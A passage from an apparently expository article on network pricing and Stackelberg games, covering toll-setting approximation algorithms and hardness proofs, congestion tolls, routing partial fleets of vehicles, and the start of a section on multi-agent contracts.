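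The new routes also have no toll roads in common, so they get simpler at every split. A route with one toll road always earns its full bound. With two toll roads, the ratio of bound to revenue is at most 1.5. Now suppose a route with four toll roads earns less than B/2. The bounds of the two new routes then add up to more than 1.5B, so one of them exceeds 0.75B. If each new route has two toll roads, the better one earns at least 0.75B/1.5 = B/2. (Uneven splits turn out no worse.) So four toll roads have a ratio of 2, and each doubling of their number adds another 1/2. For m toll roads the ratio is at most

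(1/2) · log₂ m + 1,

which is 6 for 1,024 toll roads. The running time is polynomial.

### Where the bound runs out

Roch and colleagues prove that a better ratio would need a tighter upper bound on revenue, using a family of networks that starts from Braess's four-junction layout. The planner owns the road from the origin to V and the road from W to the destination, and each has a toll-free road of cost 2 beside it. The link from V to W costs nothing. Toll-free roads from the origin to W and from V to the destination cost 1 each.

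Avoiding both tolls costs 1 + 2 = 3, so the bound is 3. But if the driver uses both toll roads, each toll can be at most 1, because a detour of cost 1 can replace either road. If the driver uses only one, its toll can be at most 2. The planner therefore earns 2 either way.

Suppose we replace each toll road, along with the free road beside it, with a copy of the whole network. There are then four toll roads and the bound is 4, but the planner still can't earn more than 2. Every further replacement doubles the number of toll roads and adds 1 to the bound, while the best revenue stays at 2. With 1,024 toll roads, the bound is 12, six times the best revenue.

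On these networks the algorithm finds the optimum, and only the bound is loose. The algorithm itself does badly if we add a toll road with a travel cost of 1 that runs straight from the origin to the destination. The planner could charge 11 for this road, but the algorithm starts from a route with zero travel cost and never examines the new road, so its tolls raise 2.

The planner could collect the whole bound in the four-junction network if it also owned the link from V to W and could pay drivers to use it. With tolls of 2, −1 and 2 along the route, the driver pays 3 and no other route is cheaper. Cristi and Schröder (2019), in *Negative Prices in Network Pricing Games*, study a nearly identical case and liken the negative toll to a discount for buying two products together. They prove that such discounts can multiply the revenue from a single driver by a factor that grows with the logarithm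 of the number of toll roads. In their examples, discounts double the revenue with 7 toll roads and triple it with 31. In series-parallel networks with one driver, discounts never help because ordinary tolls collect the full bound, and a fast algorithm can find those tolls.

### The same toll on every road

A much cruder method, from *Stackelberg Network Pricing Games* (Briest, Hoefer and Krysta, 2008), does almost as well. The planner puts the same toll on every road it owns, tries tolls of 1, 1 + ε, (1 + ε)² and so on, up to the cost of the cheapest toll-free route, and keeps the one that earns the most.

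To see why this works, suppose a single driver meets three toll roads in a row, and the free roads beside them have travel costs of 6, 3 and 2 again. If all three toll roads charge the same toll, the driver uses one of them at a toll of 6, two at 3 and three at 2, so the planner earns at most 6, as with three drivers and one bridge. But the planner can now collect 11 by charging 6, 3 and 2 on the separate roads.

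Let s₁ be the amount the driver saves by using one toll road free of charge, s₂ the additional saving from a second, and so on. If these savings shrink with each added road, the driver uses j toll roads when each has a toll of s_j. The revenue R from the best common toll is therefore at least j·s_j, so s_j ≤ R/j. The sum of the savings is the bound that Roch and colleagues use, so that bound is at most R·H_m. If the savings don't shrink steadily, Briest and colleagues average them over groups of roads and get the same result. The gaps between the tolls tested add a factor of 1 + ε, so the ratio is (1 + ε)·H_m.

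For 1,024 toll roads, H_m is about 7.5, while the route-splitting algorithm's factor is 6. But the single price works for any customer whose own problem is easy to solve, such as a firm buying the cheapest set of cables that connects all its offices.

It is also far better with many drivers. For k drivers, the ratio is (1 + ε)·(H_k + H_m), or about 15 for 1,000 drivers and 1,000 toll roads. The planner could instead run the route-splitting algorithm for each driver separately and keep the tolls that earn the most, but its guaranteed ratio grows in proportion to k and would be about 6,000 in this example. Briest and colleagues also show that, under standard complexity assumptions, no fast algorithm can have a ratio below some power of log k plus the same power of log m, which leaves only a small gap between the known guarantee and the best possible one.

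Setting tolls is harder when drivers represent different volumes of traffic, such as a fleet of 500 lorries and a single car. The proven ratio of the single price then rises to (1 + ε)·m². This ratio no longer depends on the number of drivers, which disproved a conjecture that no such ratio was possible. In this case, any fast algorithm must have a ratio that grows at least as fast as some power of m.

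### How hard is one driver?

These lower bounds rely on conflicts between drivers, so they don't apply when there is only one. Roch and colleagues proved the one-driver problem strongly NP-hard by reduction from 3-SAT. Joret's *Stackelberg Network Pricing is Hard to Approximate* (2008) then used a similar network to prove it APX-hard.

Joret's network is a row of n stages, one for each clause of the formula. In every stage the driver can take one of three toll roads, which stand for the clause's three literals, or a free road of cost 2. A trip that uses only free roads costs 2n, so the planner can't earn more than that.

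The network penalizes contradictions with toll-free shortcuts. If stage 3 contains "p" and stage 10 contains "not p", a shortcut runs from the end of the toll road for "p" to the start of the toll road for "not p". Its travel cost is 1 for each stage it skips, or 6 in this example.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the planner charges 2 on one true literal in every stage and a prohibitive toll on all the other roads. No shortcut connects two true literals, so the driver pays 2n. If no assignment comes close to satisfying every clause, a route that avoids contradictions has many stages with no toll road. A route that contains a contradiction has a shortcut, which limits the tolls between its two ends to 1 per stage instead of 2.

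A contradiction between neighbouring stages would cost the planner nothing, so Joret orders the clauses to keep contradictory ones at least n/624 stages apart. Each contradiction then costs at least 1/2,496 of the maximum revenue. At best, the result rules out approximation ratios below about 1.0004.

In 2009 two papers raised the threshold to 2 by replacing 3-SAT with problems in which either all the conditions can hold at once or only a tiny fraction can. In the second case, the planner can barely do better than 1 per stage. *Stackelberg Pricing is Hard to Approximate within 2 − ε* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2009) proved that achieving any fixed ratio below 2 is NP-hard. *Improved Hardness of Approximation for Stackelberg Shortest-Path Pricing* (Briest and Khanna, 2009) obtained a threshold that approaches 2 as the network grows. This second result relies on the stronger assumption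 that some problems in NP take longer than n^(c·log n) steps for every constant c.

This kind of network can't be used to prove a threshold above 2. If the planner charges 1 on every toll road, a shortcut costs as much as the tolls it avoids, so the driver has no reason to take it. The planner then earns n, which is at least half the optimum. Briest and Khanna asked whether a threshold that grows with the network is possible.

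For a single driver, the best ratio a fast algorithm can achieve could therefore be anywhere between 2 and (1/2)·log₂ m + 1. Cristi and Schröder still gave 2 as the threshold in 2019, and Scheder and Tantow cite nothing newer on drivers' routes in their brief history of the problem. With 1,024 toll roads, a planner can use a known fast algorithm to earn at least a sixth of the optimum, and nobody has ruled out a fast algorithm that guarantees half.

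### Tolls on congested roads

On real roads, travel times depend on traffic, and a higher toll usually drives traffic away gradually rather than all at once. In the opening example, where road A always takes 1 hour and road B takes x hours, a toll t on B earns t·(1 − t). Revenue is highest at t = 1/2, which also minimizes delay.

The toll that maximizes revenue also minimizes delay only because road A never slows down. Suppose instead that A takes 1 hour plus the share of drivers who use it. With a toll of t on B, the share of drivers on B is 1 − t/2, and revenue is highest at t = 1, twice the toll that minimizes delay. Half the drivers then take each road, and the total travel time is 1, the same as with no toll.

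Beck, Labbé and Schmidt (2024), in *Toll Setting with Robust Wardrop Equilibrium Conditions Under Budgeted Uncertainty*, turn the congested problem into a single-level program with large constants M and one binary variable for each combination of road and traffic stream. Their formulation allows different costs for cars and lorries and lets traffic on one road slow down traffic on another. They also consider drivers who guard against unexpected delays, and find in a case study that such caution can raise toll revenue substantially.

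Anjos and Neto avoid both M and the binary variables when each road's travel time is αf + β, where f is its own traffic. For fixed tolls, the drivers' equilibrium minimizes Beckmann's potential, which is now

Σ (αf²/2 + (β + t)·f).

This minimization has a dual, a maximization problem whose value never exceeds the potential of any traffic pattern. Let d be the volume of a traffic stream and let π be a number no greater than the cost of any of its routes, tolls included. If we fill in the road costs that the traffic f produces, the dual value is

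Σ d·π − Σ αf²/2,

where the first sum runs over streams and the second over roads. The two values can be equal only at an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to require that the potential be no greater than the dual value, which rearranges to

Σ t·f + Σ (αf² + βf) ≤ Σ d·π.

The left side is the drivers' total cost in tolls and time. The right side is at most what that total would be if every driver were on a cheapest route. The left side can't be smaller than this cheapest-route total, so the inequality holds only if every used route is a cheapest one, which is Wardrop's condition. On the original two roads with a toll of 1/2, the even split gives 1/4 + 3/4 = 1 on the left and 1 on the right. If everybody took road B at that toll, the left side would be 3/2 and the right side would still be 1.

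One inequality has replaced all the complementarity conditions. The planner maximizes Σ t·f, and these products of toll and traffic are the only nonconvex part of the program. The number of routes can still be huge, and each has its own limit on π. Much as Li and Zardini added robotaxi routes, Anjos and Neto start with a few of these limits and add others only when a shortest-path calculation shows that the solution violates them. This never took more than five rounds in their main tests.

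The experiments compared the two formulations on the road network of Sioux Falls, a 12-junction part of it, and a 74-junction network of Eastern Massachusetts. The planner owned between 2 and 10 toll roads, and each run was limited to 30 minutes.

| Network | Test problems | Solved by Beck and colleagues' formulation | Solved by Anjos and Neto's formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Sioux Falls, 12 junctions | 55 | 33 | 52 |
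| Sioux Falls, 24 junctions | 55 | 7 | 35 |
| Eastern Massachusetts, 74 junctions | 60 | 0 | 26 |

"Solved" means that the solver proved its tolls optimal. The older formulation found no valid solution in time on 45 of the 60 Massachusetts problems, while the new one always found one. The tests used travel times of the form αf + β. The new formulation requires this form, so it can't handle the Bureau of Public Roads formula, which has a fourth-power term.

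The older formulation often found good tolls without proving that they were good. On the smallest network, whenever a run timed out after finding a solution, its tolls were within 0.9 percent of the optimum, but the bound it computed typically guaranteed only that they were within about 21 percent.

The size of a problem poorly predicted its difficulty. With ten toll roads on the smallest network, the new formulation took 28 seconds to solve for 132 traffic streams, but it did not finish within 30 minutes for 8 streams.

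The highest permitted toll mattered a great deal. The standard tests capped each toll at the road's travel time when empty. Anjos and Neto also tried half that cap and no cap at all on the 55 smallest problems. (Even without a cap, no useful toll can exceed what a driver would pay to avoid the slowest conceivable toll-free trip, so the tolls stay finite.)

| Cap on tolls | Solved by Beck and colleagues' formulation | Solved by Anjos and Neto's formulation |
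|---|---|---|
| Half the standard cap | 41 | 55 |
| Standard cap | 33 | 52 |
| No cap | 8 | 23 |

The reason is how solvers handle the products t·f. They enclose each product between linear bounds, then split the ranges of tolls and traffic into smaller pieces until the bounds are tight. If the toll can be anything up to T and the traffic anything up to F, the upper bound in the middle of the range is TF/2 but the true product is TF/4, and doubling the cap T doubles this error. Loosening the cap also raises revenue. Among the problems solved at all three settings, revenue rose by a median factor of 2.34 from the tightest setting to the loosest.

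Without a cap, the new formulation's advantage is also smaller. Thirty-one problems remained unsolved under both formulations. On the 21 of these where both found valid tolls, the older formulation's tolls were better on average, with a proven gap to the optimum of about 20 percent, compared with 38 percent for the new one.

For planners who don't need a proof of optimality, Anjos and Neto offer two heuristics that work with a limited list of routes. Each adds a route to the list whenever drivers would prefer it to the listed ones. When a heuristic finishes, the traffic is a true equilibrium and the tolls would raise the computed revenue, but a route missing from the list might have allowed higher revenue. The faster heuristic imposes the complementarity conditions directly and lets the solver branch on them. It averaged under 12 seconds on every network and found the optimum in 113 of the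 115 problems with a known optimum. Neither heuristic ever fell short by more than 0.2 percent.

This accuracy depends on the starting routes. Anjos and Neto normally start with the routes that drivers take at zero tolls and at the highest permitted tolls. When they started with only the second set, the faster heuristic missed the optimum in 11 of 53 problems, once by 11 percent. Drivers avoid the toll roads at the highest tolls, so that set leaves out many routes that could earn the planner money.

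## Using tolls or a controlled fleet to cut total travel time

A public road authority usually wants to reduce total travel time rather than raise revenue. If it can put any toll on any road, and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, it can do as well as a planner who dictates every route. The problem becomes hard when single agents are big enough to delay one another noticeably, or when the planner can't charge tolls and can only choose the routes of some of the vehicles.

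### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

Let c(f) be the travel time on a road with traffic f. One more driver adds c(f) + f·c′(f) to the total travel time. The first term is the driver's own travel time, and the second is the delay to everybody else on the road. A marginal-cost toll charges drivers the second term. In the opening example, this is the toll of 1/2 on road B.

These tolls work on any network where the total travel time is a convex function of the traffic. Let g be the traffic pattern that minimizes total travel time, which the planner can compute by convex optimization. No shift of traffic between routes can lower the total at g, so every used route has the lowest sum of c(g) + g·c′(g) over its roads among routes with the same endpoints. If the planner charges g·c′(g) on every road, this sum equals a driver's travel time plus tolls, so g is a Wardrop equilibrium. If travel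 times strictly rise with traffic, the equilibrium traffic on each road is unique, so no equilibrium under these tolls has a higher total travel time.

On Braess's network with the shortcut open, the planner would charge a toll equivalent to half an hour on each of the two x-hour roads. If the drivers split evenly between the two original routes, travel time plus tolls comes to 2 hours on all three routes, so nobody gains by switching to the shortcut. The journey itself takes 3/2 hours, as it would if the planner closed the shortcut.

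Calculating these tolls directly requires knowing how travel times depend on traffic. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Bhaskar, Ligett et al., 2014) shows that a planner with a target traffic pattern can instead find tolls by trial. The planner sets tolls, observes the resulting equilibrium and adjusts the tolls. The algorithm searches for a combination of travel-time functions and tolls that would produce the target. Each failed trial yields a linear inequality that the current guess violates and the true combination satisfies, so the search region shrinks quickly. A polynomial number of trials is enough to find tolls that produce the target, though the planner may never learn the true travel-time functions, because different functions can lead to the same traffic.

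The method also works when the planner isn't allowed to toll some roads. But a planner who doesn't know the travel times can't compute the ideal traffic pattern, so the target must come from another source, such as a limit on traffic near schools and hospitals.

### When single agents matter

Now suppose there are finitely many agents, and each must choose one whole route. This is an example of an atomic congestion game, in which each agent chooses one option from its own list, and each option is a set of resources, such as the roads on a route or the machines that a job needs. The cost of using a resource depends only on how many agents use it. If x agents use a resource at a cost of c(x) each, it adds x·c(x) to the total cost.

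Marginal-cost tolls can do harm here. Suppose two lorries each choose between roads A and B, and each road takes x hours when x lorries use it. One lorry starts next to road A and the other next to road B, and each would need an extra 1.5 hours to reach the farther road. Without tolls, each lorry takes the nearer road whatever the other does, because that takes at most 2 hours and the alternative takes at least 2.5. The total travel time is 2 hours.

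The marginal-cost toll is zero for a lorry that has the road to itself and 1 hour for each of two lorries that share it. Suppose each lorry is on the other's road, where it takes 2.5 hours and pays no toll. If one of them returned to its own road, it would have to share it, which would take 2 hours plus a toll of 1 hour. Neither moves, so the tolls have created a bad equilibrium with a total travel time of 5 hours instead of 2.

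If the extra drive takes 2 hours, this bad pattern is still barely an equilibrium, and its total travel time is three times the optimum. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias proved in 2005 that the price of anarchy without tolls is only 2.5 for affine travel times.

### Why dictating the routes is also hard

With finitely many agents, minimizing the total cost is NP-hard even if every agent obeys the planner. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, determined exactly how well a fast algorithm can do. Their proof uses a building block that is cheap if the agents coordinate and expensive if they don't. The smallest one has two agents and four resources:

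| | First agent uses | Second agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Row 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |

Let each resource cost x per user when it has x users. If both agents choose the same row, every resource has one user and the total cost is 4. If they choose different rows, one resource has two users, two have one and the last has none, so the total is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

In larger blocks with h agents, each agent uses 1/h of the resources. If all the agents choose different rows, the users spread over the resources as if each agent had picked its share at random. The ratio between the two costs is then 2 − 1/h, which is 1.5 for two agents and approaches 2 as h grows.

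Paccagnan and Gairing link many of these blocks, so that an agent's choice of option fixes its row in several blocks at once. They start from the known NP-hard problem of distinguishing two cases. In one, the agents can agree on a row in every block. In the other, the agents are all in different rows in almost every block, whatever they choose. An algorithm with an approximation ratio below 2 could tell these cases apart.

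When h is large, the number of users of a resource in the uncoordinated case follows a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of successes when there are many independent chances and each is unlikely to succeed. With a mean of 1, a Poisson variable is 0 with probability 0.37, 1 with probability 0.37, 2 with probability 0.18 and higher with probability 0.08. For a general cost function c, the blocks can be built around any number x of users per resource, and the hardness factor is

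ρ = the supremum over x = 1, 2, 3, ... of E[P·c(P)] / (x·c(x)),

where P is a Poisson variable with mean x and E denotes the expected value. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a ratio below ρ. The result holds if c never falls and x·c(x) is convex.

For c(x) = x, the numerator is E[P²] = x² + x, so the fraction is 1 + 1/x, which has its maximum of 2 at x = 1. For polynomial costs of degree 1, 2, 3 and 4, the factors are 2, 5, 15 and 52. These are Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set of objects into groups. If costs grow exponentially, ρ is infinite and no finite ratio is possible.

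The factor of 52 for degree-4 costs can be much smaller for road traffic, because the Bureau of Public Roads formula, which has degree 4, also has a large constant term, the travel time on an empty road. For affine costs αx + β, for example, the factor is 1 + α/(α + β), so a road that takes 9 minutes plus 1 minute per vehicle has a factor of only 1.1.

With the constants that engineers commonly use, a road with a capacity of 1,000 cars has a travel time proportional to 1 + 0.15·(x/1,000)⁴ and a factor of about 1.004. The fraction is highest at roughly 2,100 cars, and a Poisson variable with that mean has a standard deviation of only 46, so random variation hardly changes the total travel time. Paccagnan and Gairing likewise find factors close to 1 for Sioux Falls and other standard test networks. The large factors apply when a few big agents share a resource, such as a handful of heavy computing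 jobs on one machine.

### Choosing routes at random

The Poisson distribution also appears in algorithms for this problem. Makarychev and Sviridenko (2014), in *Solving Optimization Problems with Diseconomies of Scale via Decoupling*, studied costs that grow faster than use, such as the power used by links in a computer network. The obvious relaxation lets each agent split among several routes. Suppose one lorry can take any of 100 parallel roads, and a road with x lorries has a total cost of x². The true cost is 1, but the relaxation sends a hundredth of a lorry down each road, at a total cost of 100 · (1/100)² = 1/100.

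Makarychev and Sviridenko's relaxation instead assigns each resource a probability for every set of agents that exactly that set uses it, and the cost is the expected cost over these sets. In the example, each road has a probability of 1/100 of carrying one whole lorry, so the total is 100 · 1/100 = 1, which is exact. The probabilities for a resource must match how often each agent uses it. The problem is tractable because the sets on different resources don't have to be consistent with one another. The linear program has exponentially many variables, but an algorithm can solve it to any accuracy by repeatedly solving small knapsack problems.

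In the rounding step, each agent independently draws one route, using the probabilities from the relaxation. Suppose each of 100 agents uses a certain road with probability 1/100. In the relaxation, the agents can take turns, so that exactly one lorry is always on the road and the cost is 1. With independent draws, the number of lorries varies. Its mean is still 1, but its expected square is 1.99. If there are n agents and each uses the road with probability 1/n, the distribution of the number of lorries approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as n grows, and the expected square approaches 2.

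Makarychev and Sviridenko prove that if the total cost of a resource is proportional to x^q, the approximation ratio is at most E[P^q] plus an arbitrarily small error, where P is a Poisson random variable with mean 1. For c(x) = x, q is 2 and the ratio is 2. For c(x) = x^2, x^3 and x^4, the ratios are again 5, 15 and 52.

For these pure powers, the algorithm matches the hardness factor. For other costs it can fall short. If c(x) = x + 1, for example, Makarychev and Sviridenko's general formula gives a ratio of 2, while ρ is 3/2. Paccagnan and Gairing close the gap with a different relaxation, which includes the effect of random draws from the start. Let v be the expected number of users of a resource, and let

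p(v) = E[P·c(P)], where P is a Poisson variable with mean v.

The relaxation chooses each agent's probabilities to minimize the sum of p(v) over all resources. This is a convex problem. Two facts connect it to the true cost:

1. If the agents draw their routes independently, the expected cost of a resource is at most p(v). Replacing each agent's yes-or-no use by a Poisson variable with the same mean can only raise the expected value of a convex cost, and a sum of independent Poisson variables is again Poisson.
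2. In the optimal assignment, every resource has a whole number x of users, and p(x) is at most ρ·x·c(x) by the definition of ρ. The minimum of the relaxation is therefore at most ρ times the true optimum.

Independent draws therefore have an expected cost of at most ρ times the optimum, so a planner whom every agent obeys can reach the best ratio that any fast algorithm could guarantee.

### Tolls that do as well as dictating

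Paccagnan and Gairing's main result is that a planner can reach the same ratio with tolls. The planner solves the relaxation and obtains v for each resource. Let F(x) be the cost plus the toll that each of x users pays. The planner sets

F(1) = p(v)/v,
F(x + 1) = (p(v) − x·c(x) + x·F(x)) / v,

and charges the difference between F(x) and c(x). (If v is zero, there is no toll.) Paccagnan and Gairing show that these tolls are never negative and that F never falls as x rises.

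For affine costs αx + β, the formula reduces to a flat toll of αv. For c(x) = x², the toll is v² + (x + 2)·v, which rises with the number of users. In the example with the two lorries, v is 1 on both roads, so the planner charges a flat toll of 1 hour on each. Equal flat tolls don't affect the lorries' choices, so each lorry uses its own road and the bad equilibrium disappears.

The proof that every equilibrium has a cost of at most ρ times the optimum takes four steps. Sums run over all resources, and x is the number of users at the equilibrium:

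1. No agent gains by switching to any other route. So no agent gains by switching to a random route drawn with the relaxation's probabilities.
2. An agent who switches pays at most F(x + 1) on each resource of the new route. Adding this up over all agents gives Σ x·F(x) ≤ Σ v·F(x + 1).
3. The formula for the tolls rearranges to x·c(x) = p(v) + x·F(x) − v·F(x + 1). The total cost is therefore at most Σ p(v).
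4. This sum is at most ρ times the optimum, as before.

The argument also works if the agents never reach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose they play the game every day and adjust their routes with a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule that makes an agent's average cost approach that of the best single route in hindsight. Step 1 and the conclusion then hold on average over the days, up to an error that shrinks as the days go on. The planner can also simulate such learners and keep the routes from the day with the lowest total cost, which gives another approximation algorithm with the same ratio.

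It follows that no quickly computable intervention, such as giving drivers information or changing the rules for sharing costs, can have a better worst-case ratio than these tolls. The tolls are optimal only in the worst case over all games with the given cost functions, and another method may do much better on a particular network. The hardness proof also relies on letting agents choose from arbitrary sets of resources. The tolls achieve the same ratio for drivers choosing routes on a map, but Paccagnan and Gairing leave open whether a quickly computable method could achieve a ratio better than ρ in that case. They also leave open how to set optimal tolls for agents of different sizes.

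A toll that changes with the number of users requires the planner to measure traffic continuously. The right value of v also depends on the whole network, so a change in one district could change the tolls in another. Paccagnan and colleagues had earlier designed tolls that avoid this second problem because each depends only on its own road's cost function. These tolls have ratios of 2.012 for affine costs and 5.101 for quadratic ones, slightly worse than the optimal 2 and 5.

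### Controlling part of the traffic

Some planners can't charge tolls but do control some of the vehicles, such as a city with a fleet of autonomous cars. This is called Stackelberg routing. The planner chooses routes for a share a of the traffic, and the remaining drivers, each negligibly small, then settle into a Wardrop equilibrium. The planner's problem is:

choose the fleet's traffic s to minimize Σ f·c(f), where f = s + y and y is an equilibrium for the other drivers given s.

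In the opening example, the planner should send the fleet, which makes up a fraction a of the traffic, down road A, which takes 1 hour. The other drivers all take road B, which then takes 1 − a hours. As long as a is at most 1/2, this has the same effect on the total time as a toll of a. A fleet with a quarter of the traffic therefore cuts the total from 1 to 13/16, and a fleet with half of it achieves the ideal 3/4. The disadvantage falls on the fleet's passengers, who spend an hour on the road while everybody else arrives sooner.

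Roughgarden proved that finding the best routes for the fleet is NP-hard even on a network of parallel roads with affine travel times. Anil Kumar and Marathe (2001) explain in *Improved Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* that the hard part is deciding which roads to leave to the other drivers and which to fill so full that the others stay away. After that, the routes are easy to find, because all the roads that the other drivers use take the same time L, and on every road that only the fleet uses, one more car adds the same amount D to the total time.

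They turn this observation into an FPTAS for travel times that are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients:

1. Guess L, D and the amount of traffic on the fleet's own roads. It is enough to try powers of a number slightly above 1.
2. For each road, compute how much traffic it would carry if it were open to the other drivers, and how much if only the fleet used it.
3. Choose a role for each road so that the amounts add up correctly at the lowest cost. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which dynamic programming solves quickly after some rounding.

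Roughgarden had already proposed a simpler rule, called Largest Latency First. The planner computes the ideal traffic pattern for all vehicles and sorts the roads by their travel time in that pattern. The fleet then fills the slowest road up to its ideal traffic, then the next slowest, and so on until it runs out of cars. If the planner controls a fraction a of the traffic on parallel roads, the total time is at most 1/a times the ideal when travel times never fall as traffic grows, and at most 4/(3 + a) times the ideal when they are affine. For a planner who controls a fifth of the traffic, these bounds are 5 and 1.25 times the ideal.

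The 1/a bound has a short proof when the other drivers stay off the fleet's roads. Suppose each of them takes L hours. The fleet's roads take at least that long, so the fleet's total time K is at least a·L. The ideal total is at least K, because the fleet's roads carry no more traffic than in the ideal pattern. The other drivers take (1 − a)·L in total, which is at most K·(1 − a)/a. The fleet and the other drivers together therefore take at most K/a, which is at most 1/a times the ideal total. Roughgarden's full proof also covers the case in which other drivers join the fleet's roads.

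For affine travel times, no rule can have a worst-case bound better than 4/(3 + a), where a is the share of traffic the planner controls. Suppose a = 1/2, the total traffic is 1, road A takes 1 hour, and road B takes 2x hours when it carries x of the traffic. The other drivers are enough to make B take 1 hour. If the fleet sends cars down B, the same number of other drivers move to A, so the total travel time is at least 1 whatever the fleet does. The lowest possible total is 7/8, with a quarter of the traffic on B. The ratio is 8/7, which equals the bound for a = 1/2.

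### Fleets on general networks

Braess's network shows why a fleet is a weaker tool than tolls. As long as the x-hour roads take less than an hour, every driver outside the fleet prefers the shortcut. The planner can only split the fleet between the two original routes, which gives a total time of 2 − a + a²/2, where a is the fleet's share of traffic. A fleet with half the traffic lowers the total from 2 to 1.625. Half-hour tolls lower it to the ideal 1.5, which a fleet can reach only if it includes every vehicle.

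Bhaskar and colleagues recount that Stackelberg routing can keep total travel time within a constant factor of the minimum on parallel roads and series-parallel networks, but that no such constant exists for general networks with arbitrarily steep travel times. They also prove that it is NP-hard to approximate the minimum average delay of drivers outside the fleet within a ratio better than 4/3.

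Better bounds on general networks are possible if travel times can't be arbitrarily steep. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) bounds the price of anarchy for a rule called Scale, which sends the fleet along every route in proportion to the ideal pattern. The analysis allows autonomous cars to affect congestion differently from cars with human drivers. Scale is the best rule on Braess's network, since it splits the fleet evenly. On the two roads of the opening example, it wastes half the fleet on road B. When the fleet is a quarter of the traffic, Scale lowers total travel time only to 0.89, compared with 0.81 for Largest Latency First.

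A planner can also try to optimize the fleet's routes numerically. Once these routes are fixed, the other drivers minimize Beckmann's potential, so the planner can replace the equilibrium constraint with an inequality between the potential and its dual, as Anjos and Neto did for tolls. *Duality Approach to Bilevel Programs with a Convex Lower Level* (Ouattara and Aswani, 2016) develops a method of this kind for any two-level program with a convex lower level.

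Their main problem was that the usual dual can jump to minus infinity, which defeats solvers that rely on slopes. For example, suppose the follower picks the smallest y between −1 and 1. If u and w are the multipliers of the lower and upper bounds, the dual value is the minimum of

y − u·(y + 1) + w·(y − 1)

over all y, which is minus infinity unless u = 1 + w. Ouattara and Aswani take the minimum over a slightly wider range than the follower's, such as −2 to 2. The dual value is then −u − w − 2·|1 − u + w|, which is finite everywhere and still has its maximum of −1 at u = 1 and w = 0. (With the range −1 to 1 itself, wrong values of u would also reach the maximum.) Adding a small multiple of y² to the follower's objective removes the remaining kink.

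Like a complementarity condition, the inequality can never hold strictly, so the planner again loosens it slightly and solves the program repeatedly, loosening it less each time. Ouattara and Aswani prove that the solutions of the loosened programs approach a solution of the original. But their proof applies to global optima, and a nonlinear solver may find only a local one, so the method is a heuristic without an approximation ratio.

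### Fleets that don't fully obey

All these methods assume that the fleet goes where the planner sends it. That is a strong assumption for Largest Latency First, which gives the fleet the slowest roads. If the fleet is people following a navigation app, they may stop using it. Brown, Nadendla and Das (2024), in *TASR*, therefore model drivers who follow a recommendation only with some probability, which falls when the recommended route turns out slower than the one they would have picked.

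The algorithm starts from the ideal traffic pattern and predicts where the drivers who ignore all advice will go. It then offers the fastest remaining routes to the groups with the least trust and the rest to the groups that always comply. In simulations on the road networks of Sioux Falls, Chicago and Sydney, it reduced congestion more than the Largest Latency First and Scale strategies did, without a large loss of trust. It has no proven approximation ratio, and the planner must know how much each group trusts the advice.

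A fleet can also have an operator who doesn't care about total travel time. *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (Goldberg and Polpinit, 2007) considers two firms that share parallel roads, where each firm minimizes its own travel time and can split its traffic. In one example, one firm has 3/5 of the traffic and the other has 2/5. The first road takes x hours when it carries a fraction x of the traffic, and the second always takes 6/5 hours. If both firms choose at the same time, each puts 2/5 of the traffic on the first road, and the total travel time is 0.88.

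If the larger firm moves first, it puts all its traffic on the x-hour road, knowing that its rival will then take a quarter of its own traffic off that road. The larger firm's time falls from 0.56 to 0.54, but the rival's rises from 0.32 to 0.39. The total rises by about 5.7 percent, to 0.93. For two firms on parallel roads with affine travel times, Goldberg and Polpinit prove that letting one firm move first never raises the total by more than 32.2 percent.

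## Paying a team whose individual effort cannot be seen

A road authority can see which roads people use and charge them accordingly, but someone who pays a team often can't see who did what. The founder of a start-up, for example, learns whether the product works but not which engineers checked their code carefully, so the founder can base pay on the product's success but not on each engineer's care. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on contracts of this kind.

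In the basic version, a joint project either succeeds, which is worth 1 to the planner, or fails, which is worth nothing. Each agent i decides whether to work, at a personal cost of c_i. If the agents in a set S work, the project succeeds with probability f(S). The planner sees only the outcome and promises each agent i a share α_i of the reward, which the agent receives only on success. The planner's problem is:

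choose shares α and a team S to maximize (1 − Σ α_i) · f(S), where S is a Nash equilibrium given α.

The planner chooses S as well as the shares because this is the optimistic version. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) began the systematic study of how hard this problem is for different functions f.

### Eliminating the agents' problem

Linear two-level programs needed KKT conditions to remove the lower level, and tolls needed a dual. Here a line of algebra is enough. Suppose the planner wants exactly the agents in S to work. Agent i in S gets α_i·f(S) − c_i by working and α_i·f(S without i) by idling. Let f_i(S) be the agent's marginal contribution, f(S) − f(S without i). The agent is willing to work if α_i·f_i(S) is at least c_i, so the lowest share that works is c_i/f_i(S). Agents outside the team get no share and have no reason to work. The planner's expected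 gain from team S is therefore

g(S) = (1 − Σ c_i/f_i(S)) · f(S),

where the sum runs over the team. The equilibrium constraint is gone, and the planner only has to find the team with the highest g. As with tolls for a single driver, setting the payments is the easy part, and all the difficulty lies in choosing among 2^n teams.

Suppose two agents each have a cost of 0.1, and the project succeeds with probability 0.5 if only the first works and 0.4 if only the second does. Hiring the first alone takes a share of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and earns the planner 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4. The value of hiring both depends on how much their work overlaps:

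| Pair's success probability | First agent's share | Second agent's share | Planner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1/0.5 = 0.20 | 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 | 0.55 · 0.9 = 0.495 |
| 0.7 | 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 | 0.1/0.2 = 0.50 | 0.17 · 0.7 = 0.117 |
| 0.65 | 0.1/0.25 = 0.40 | 0.1/0.15 = 0.67 | negative |

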